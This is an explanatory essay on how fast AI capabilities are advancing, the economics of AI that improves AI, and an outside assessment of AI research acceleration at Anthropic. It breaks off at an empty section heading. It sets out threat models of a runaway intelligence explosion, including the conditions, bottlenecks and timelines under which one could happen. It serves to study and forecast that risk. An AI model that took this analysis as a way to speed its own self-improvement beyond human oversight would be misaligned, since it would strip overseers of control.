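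METR (2026) reports that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in its original data. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a more recent doubling time of about four months. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon would reach about 11 hours by December 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and about 36 hours if it doubled every four.

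### A change of slope in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date, and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

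The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them heavily on tasks whose answers can be checked. Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. In a later analysis, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

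In Epoch's figures for mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at about 137 and the line for other models was at about 133. By this estimate, the initial jump equaled roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. The jump was real but far smaller than the century of progress that AI Impacts required, and the faster progress since then has mattered more.

It is less clear how well the pair of lines will predict the next few years, because several steadily steepening curves fitted some of the measures nearly as well. If progress sped up because of a single change of method in 2024, it could continue at the new pace or slow down again once developers have got what they can out of the method. If progress is instead following a steepening curve, it will keep getting faster. Epoch also cautions that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where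 training on verifiable tasks works best.

The ECI and the time horizon agree on the rate of progress. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months. They also share some weaknesses, since both depend heavily on tasks a computer can grade, and developers can train for the benchmarks.

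METR's measure is also running out of long tasks, and METR considers results above 16 hours on its old set unreliable. Of the 31 tasks in that set that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update based on much longer and more open-ended work. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but judgment lagged. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

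### The Mythos jump and the November record

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Its apparent lead over the trend depends on who measured it and which index they used. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Outsiders who converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale got about 161 when the trend was slightly below 160, which would put the model only about five weeks ahead. Todd's best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's scale.

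Researchers also disagree about how large the jump was in hacking, the skill that drew the most attention. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* puts the model's lead in cybersecurity at a few weeks at most, and finds it essentially level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The same analysis finds a lead of a month or two on many other benchmarks, and about three months on one demanding software test. If the length of task that an AI can complete doubles every four months, seven months of progress more than triples it.

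Todd considers four possible causes. The result could be a fluke, helped by Anthropic catching up on the index. Anthropic could have increased its training compute unusually sharply. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. The model might have learned general skills of planning and correcting mistakes, in which case AI should soon manage even longer tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. Todd thinks a fluke or a large training run most likely. A large run would resemble the Great Eastern, since Anthropic couldn't keep multiplying its compute at that rate.

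Later models support both sides. Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, scored 162.5 on Epoch's index, within a point of the trend, which suggests that Mythos Preview did not begin a lasting break, at least on that index. But the public sees only the models that companies release. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models could be read as showing a single step at Mythos, whereas its internal models show a continuing acceleration. He also summarises an investigation at Anthropic in which METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's own work on research.

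On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index. The expected score that week was about 168, based on the trend of 14 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. The top of Epoch's 90% prediction interval was almost exactly 174, so a score that high had about a one-in-twenty chance if the trend had not changed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, which makes luck at one company a less likely explanation.

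Part of the lead may come from changes in the scale, because Epoch recalculates every score when it adds benchmarks and results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model a score of 166, and Epoch later listed it at 169. The trend line used data from 1 September, so comparing it with a November score could exaggerate the gap by a few points. A further acceleration is plausible, but the next few releases will be better evidence than this one.

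### From unreliable multiplication to the Riemann hypothesis

AI's progress looks most like a jump in mathematics. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4, then the leading model, correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. Small mistakes accumulated over the many steps of a long multiplication, as in the table above.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35, enough for a gold medal. In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores of 42. The best score rose steadily, by seven points a year.

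Experts still underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 Christiano recorded forecasts from his argument with Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano had put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at no less than 16%. Neither thought it likely, but it happened, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is modest evidence that gradualists expected too little, though progress can be faster than forecast without being discontinuous.

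Scores on research-level problems rose much more abruptly. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of unpublished problems, the hardest of which can take specialists weeks. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier as recently as early 2026. Fable 5 scored 88%. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

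Better ability explains much of this. Epoch's mathematics index was one of the three measures that accelerated with reasoning models, and mathematics has remained a strong point. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. But the FrontierMath scores don't require a sudden leap in ability. Opus 4.5 scores about 150 on the general index and Fable 5 more than 162, and a gain of that size can take a model from near the bottom of a benchmark to near the top.

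Measurement accounts for some of the rest. An audit corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, and scores rose across the board, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The rankings stayed much the same, so the errors had lowered every model's score. Fable 5's 88% comes from the corrected version. If Opus 4.5's score came from the old one, part of the rise comes from the corrections. Proofs are also an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is 95% complete leaves it unproved, and outsiders may see no result until the proof is finished.

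Spending then helped determine when that day came. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent running nonstop. Such an effort makes sense only because a computer can check the results and discard the failures. The Riemann proof was also inefficient at first. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that it ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof, and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

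People contributed too, though how much is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the jump in AI capability was smaller than the headlines suggested.

AI's mathematical ability seems to have improved quickly and fairly continuously since 2024, and developers added a great deal of compute. Its discoveries arrived suddenly because a theorem is either proved or not. The closest thing to a jump in the underlying ability came earlier, with the first reasoning models, and few people outside the field noticed it.

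### Why smooth progress can have abrupt effects

A small gain on Epoch's index can also accompany a large gain in paid work. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports results for three models on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, matched or beat the human professional on 8.3% of projects. Claude Fable 5, released twelve days later, did so on 16.1%. The number of projects a client could hand over nearly doubled, although the two models were less than five points apart on Epoch's index, or about four months of ordinary progress. Epoch's index isn't a precise guide to such effects, because GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher on it than Opus 4.8 but completed fewer projects.

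Release schedules also create jumps. A company may improve a model a little every week but release it only twice a year, so customers get months of improvement at once. If the company keeps its best model to itself for several months, the jump is larger.

Prices create thresholds as well, and for ecosystems these may matter more than test scores. Suppose a remote deposit contains ore worth $100 million but finding and extracting it costs $130 million, so nobody mines it. If AI lowers the cost by 10% a year, it falls to $117 million, then about $105 million, then about $95 million, and a mine becomes profitable in the third year. If hundreds of other deposits have similar costs, most of them become profitable at around the same time. An agency that tracked only applications for new mines would see almost none for two years and then a rush, even though the cost had been falling at the same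 rate throughout.

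## Under what conditions would AI that improves AI run away?

In that example, mining costs fall by the same 10% every year. That percentage could grow if AI took over both the research that makes mining cheaper and the research that improves AI. This could happen without a capability jump, as long as each improvement in AI sped up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists have written this condition as equations, which show what to measure to tell whether AI is about to run away.

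### The loop and its workforce

Suppose an AI company finds a better training algorithm. With the same chips, it can now train a more capable model, or one that needs less compute to run, so it can run more copies. It uses the new model for AI research, and the next improvement comes sooner. That improvement makes the automated workforce larger or more skilled again. The loop needs no new chips, so economists usually study it with compute held fixed. It can also run much faster than a loop that depends on factories.

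Automated AI research could have a far larger workforce than today's leading AI companies, which employ thousands of people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan, Winter and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and it includes computing power that now serves customers.

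The feedback loop in AI might be stronger than those in older technologies because an automated research workforce would grow with every gain in efficiency. Better chips run better chip-design software, but the number of chip designers didn't double whenever chips became twice as fast. Even so, the equations show that the explosion Good considered certain might never happen.

### Adding up the feedback

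Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the conditions under which AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour and compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If 1% more fishing boats bring in 0.6% more fish, the elasticity of the catch with respect to boats is 0.6.

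The simplest version of their model has three elasticities:

- **Direct effect:** how much a 1% improvement in algorithms changes the speed at which researchers find further improvements, if AI gives them no extra help.
- **Algorithms to capability:** how much a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the capability of AI models.
- **Capability to progress:** how much a 1% rise in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms.

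Progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (algorithms to capability × capability to progress) > 1

The effects of the two links in the loop multiply because the second link acts on the output of the first. The threshold for runaway growth is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. When algorithms are 1% better, researchers have to add 1% more improvement each month to keep the growth rate constant.

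If, hypothetically, the direct effect is 0.3 and the two links are 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.7, and progress slows down unless people add more researchers or chips. If AI then learns to do more of the research, so that the last link rises to 1.6, the total becomes 0.3 + (0.5 × 1.6) = 1.1 and progress becomes self-sustaining. The total could later fall back below 1 if either link weakened enough.

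Cunningham and colleagues report that the direct effect is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms have similar results. An acceleration would therefore have to come through the capability loop.

### What the returns to research effort imply

If AI does all of the research, whether it runs away depends on whether the returns to research effort, r, are above 1, the level at which a growing AI workforce exactly offsets diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues define r as λ/β, where λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to research labour and β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

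This is the same test as before. The direct effect is 1 − β. With full automation and fixed compute, doubling the quality of the software doubles the company's effective workforce, so the loop adds λ. The total, 1 − β + λ, exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. More intuitively, r is the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the work ever done on AI makes the software four times as good.

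For a worked example, take λ as 1, so that twice the workforce makes progress twice as fast. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(−(r−1)/r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings go like this:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.72 | about 10 days | 1 year 9 months |
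| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3 years 2 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. That takes a generation if r is 0.7 and less than two years if r is 1.9. If r is only slightly above 1, at 1.2 for example, the acceleration sustains itself but saves less than two years over the first ten doublings.

With r at 1.9, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 21 months. In mathematics, a point at which a quantity becomes infinite is called a singularity. The equation no longer describes reality at that point, because some limit would intervene first, but it could still be a good guide to the months before.

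Chan and colleagues identify four kinds of friction that could slow or stop the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that inevitably take a long time.

### Diminishing returns

Researchers can make each discovery only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Extra researchers also duplicate each other's work. Since r already accounts for both problems, the dispute is about the value of r.

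Researchers usually estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. If software has improved faster than effort has grown, r is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that r has probably been above 1 for AI. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9.

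Chan and colleagues averaged those figures across the subfields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and calculated that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months, and AI would then advance as far in five weeks as it now does in a year. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most of these models assume that researchers get in each other's way and that λ is at most 1. With a λ of 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

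The value of r is much less certain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last, for language models, the most relevant subfield, excludes a loop that fizzles out. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

All of these estimates are probably too high, because they come from years when compute was growing very fast. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, only about 2.6-fold of that was independent of scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find far fewer improvements that depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues are less pessimistic. They suggest that researchers developed algorithms for large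 scales because they knew more compute was coming, and would look for other kinds if the supply were fixed.

Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

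Nobody has seen a research workforce grow a hundredfold in a year or two, and Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested these models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses limits on how much research can happen at the same time. If researchers need one result before they can state the next problem, adding a million researchers does little to shorten the wait. And r must eventually fall below 1, because there are physical limits to what a given computer can do, though the loop would have a much larger effect if it reached those limits after thirty doublings rather than three.

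### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need compute to test ideas. A training method can work well on a small model and fail on a large one. If an automated workforce grows a thousandfold while the compute for experiments stays the same, most of the new researchers may be left waiting to run their experiments.

How much that matters depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes, which can replace each other, or complements, which are useful only in combination. They are substitutes if good researchers can make up for a lack of compute by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, but complements if every promising idea needs a large test, however well thought out it is. The elasticity of substitution measures this, and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

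Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time. The more a company shifts towards the input that has become cheaper, the easier it must be to replace one with the other. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. An explosion would then require only that r be above 1.

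Their second model accounts for the growing size of leading AI models. It measures research compute by the number of near-full-size training runs it could support, assuming that an informative experiment has to grow along with the model it is meant to improve. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs labour and large experiments in fixed proportions. Software progress could then run away only if it would also accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

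The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed, the second result could be badly wrong.

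The underlying disagreement is about how much developers can learn about large models from small experiments. Developers already predict the performance of big training runs from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, a company that learns to rely on tests a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many, and then compute limits it again. One such improvement therefore isn't enough, and the AI workforce would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the final model by the same proportion.

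### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work in a research project almost instantly, but people still need as long as before to do the rest. The project goes at most ten times faster, however good AI becomes at its share. For progress to keep accelerating, the human share has to keep shrinking.

Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, built a model that separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Most earlier models combine the two. Taken literally, they imply that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that AI runs away only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining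 tasks, which limits the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same compute over more tasks and gains no additional workers.

Capability and efficiency therefore each have their own version of r, and both must exceed 1. For capability, Tadepalli's main estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate is based on the growth of METR's time horizon. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's collection, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. For efficiency, the estimate is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

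Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of them, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and old. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Better figures on how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the model about whether an explosion occurs, more than better figures on everything else combined.

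On this account, the remaining human tasks are unlikely to be what holds AI back, but the estimate for capability is less reliable than its size suggests. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, and it relies on 96 software and research tasks. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did all of the engineering but failed on judgment. Deciding to abandon a research direction might take a scientist an hour and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. The model also leaves out compute for experiments. It may err in the other direction too, because it treats an AI with better judgment than any human researcher as only a more efficient worker.

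Uneven automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two parts, only one of which AI is good at improving. Suppose each part accounts for $50 of the $100 cost of running a model. If AI makes its part ten times cheaper, the total falls to $55. Another tenfold improvement lowers it only to $50.50. Anyone who measured progress during the first improvement would see an acceleration and might wrongly expect it to last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with parts whose performance is easy to check, such as the speed of existing models, and less with new model designs.

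### Training runs and other waits

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers are available. The largest training runs can last three months or more. In the table above, the last doubling at an r of 1.9 takes about 10 days, so a company that trained each model from scratch would need every new model to achieve about nine such doublings to keep up that pace.

The standard equations for an intelligence explosion treat feedback as continuous, but Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford University, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the mathematics changes when feedback happens in steps, as real feedback does. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel back. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some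 minimum above zero, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then. It can still grow faster than any exponential. For a singularity, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero fast enough. Waits of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit.

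In an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, computing speeds double in two years, and then programs running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one takes three months. Speed then never becomes infinite, but it still rises 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start.

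Ord thinks a real explosion might go through similar phases. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the generation time stopped falling, and level off as AI approached some ceiling. The new rate might depend on which improvement loop mattered most. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, a better main training run takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Very short loops probably run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways around long training runs, such as improving one model repeatedly after its main training, but say it is unclear how far these can go.

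Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from a few months or years of returns. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming, but capability would never reach infinity if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points each month.

Ord told the interviewer Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. But AI could be dangerous without one. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year. That would be little better for the animals in a forest than an intelligence explosion.

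### How close is the loop to the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how much AI would have to help researchers for the acceleration to sustain itself. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year, which puts the returns to research at 1. Judging by past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must roughly double research effort in turn, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. At 14 points a year, gaining one point takes a little under a month.

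To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 gave no clear sign that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

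The true figure is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and if it was really twofold, each point corresponded to about 4%. People's work is also only one input to research, so speeding it up raises total research effort by less. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably help more per point than earlier ones. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't crossed the threshold but think it is probably getting close.

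The threshold is uncertain too. With returns to research of 1.4, about the average that Chan and colleagues used, a point would need to be worth only 11%. With the 0.83 estimated for chess, it would need to be worth more than 18%. The 15% figure is therefore too uncertain for researchers to identify a particular day when AI crosses the threshold. The calculation is still useful because it ties a general worry to quantities that AI companies could measure, such as how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

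### Loops beyond software

The fixed supply of compute is a simplification, because AI could also design better chips and earn money to pay for more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include both effects, with discoveries in one field helping research in others and higher economic output paying for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity follows within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. Tasks that resist automation don't prevent the singularity if automation advances fast enough. Six years from now would be within the near term as defined here, but the simulation's six years begin when software research is fully automated, which hasn't happened. Ord's objection to singularities also applies to this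 simulation.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops seem more likely to work but are slower, because they depend on equipment and factories. A slow industrial loop could be worse for ecosystems than a fast software loop, since it takes land, water and minerals from the start.

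### Would everything accelerate, or only software?

The loop only requires AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate for years while broad ones improved at an ordinary rate. The researchers consider this more likely in the near term than all capabilities accelerating, and they expect the fastest progress on tasks whose results can be checked.

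Ord similarly warns that even an infinite time horizon on METR's test, which is possible in principle, would mean only that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Such an AI could still be slow to learn new skills or lack creativity, and it might do badly at open-ended work even with unlimited compute.

In fields such as biology, Chan and colleagues expect that AI might have to learn from slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. This makes a large difference to the threat to ecosystems, because an explosion confined to software and mathematics could reach a ceiling and end before it changed the use of any land beyond the sites of its data centres. Hacking is a partial exception, because software controls dams, pumps and power stations.

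The separation might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way of learning from very few examples. Computers could test such an algorithm, and it would help with almost every other kind of work. Tom Davidson relies on the same possibility in his reply to people who expect a shortage of data. If such a method exists and automated researchers can find it, a narrow acceleration could become a broad one quite suddenly. If not, AI would still have to learn physical work one field at a time, limited by how fast that work can be done in mines, on farms and in rivers.

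## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and how soon could superintelligence follow?

AI companies hold most of the data that would show whether AI is already speeding up its own development, and outsiders rarely see it. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to some of its internal data on AI research and development (R&D). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and led several well-known forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner.

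### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and the use of AI agents, and interviewed about fifteen staff. Anthropic turned down a few of the team's data requests. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

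Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff disagreed, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR had reasons to expect little acceleration. Improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute, so a marked speed-up would need some other input to grow very fast.

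The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, but almost all were near two, according to Rodriguez in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement).

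The estimate depends partly on models the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had earlier calculated a speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

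When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may not be real, because its older models may have been better than their scores suggested. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make it look slower than it is in the comparison.

If AI progress continued at 1.4 times its old pace until 2036, the decade would bring what used to take 14 years. At twice the old pace, it would bring what used to take 20. For ecosystems, the difference between these rates matters less than whether the rate keeps rising.

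### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI's own contribution accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considers the figure very uncertain. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. Other causes, which Anthropic had METR redact, probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez points out that the timing is consistent with AI contributing, because Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at that time.

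AI works mostly as an assistant at Anthropic. One researcher said people can find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of model training, though staff reported early signs that it might soon. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, data or compute would block progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident about them.

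Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

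That reason is believable, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. But the 80% figure depends almost entirely on METR's judgment. The public evidence shows that progress sped up but much less about why.

METR also lists ways it could be wrong. The index mostly covers tasks that a computer can check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look impressive. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated practical gains. For example, AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been rising much faster than before, even though it has been proving famous conjectures.

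### A threshold that Anthropic set for itself

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two times and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic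 risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, from the news site KSL, includes METR's blunter comment that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has passed the threshold. The company and its outside assessor therefore now agree on the rough size of the speed-up, despite their disagreement in August.

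### Why doubling progress takes far more than double the labour

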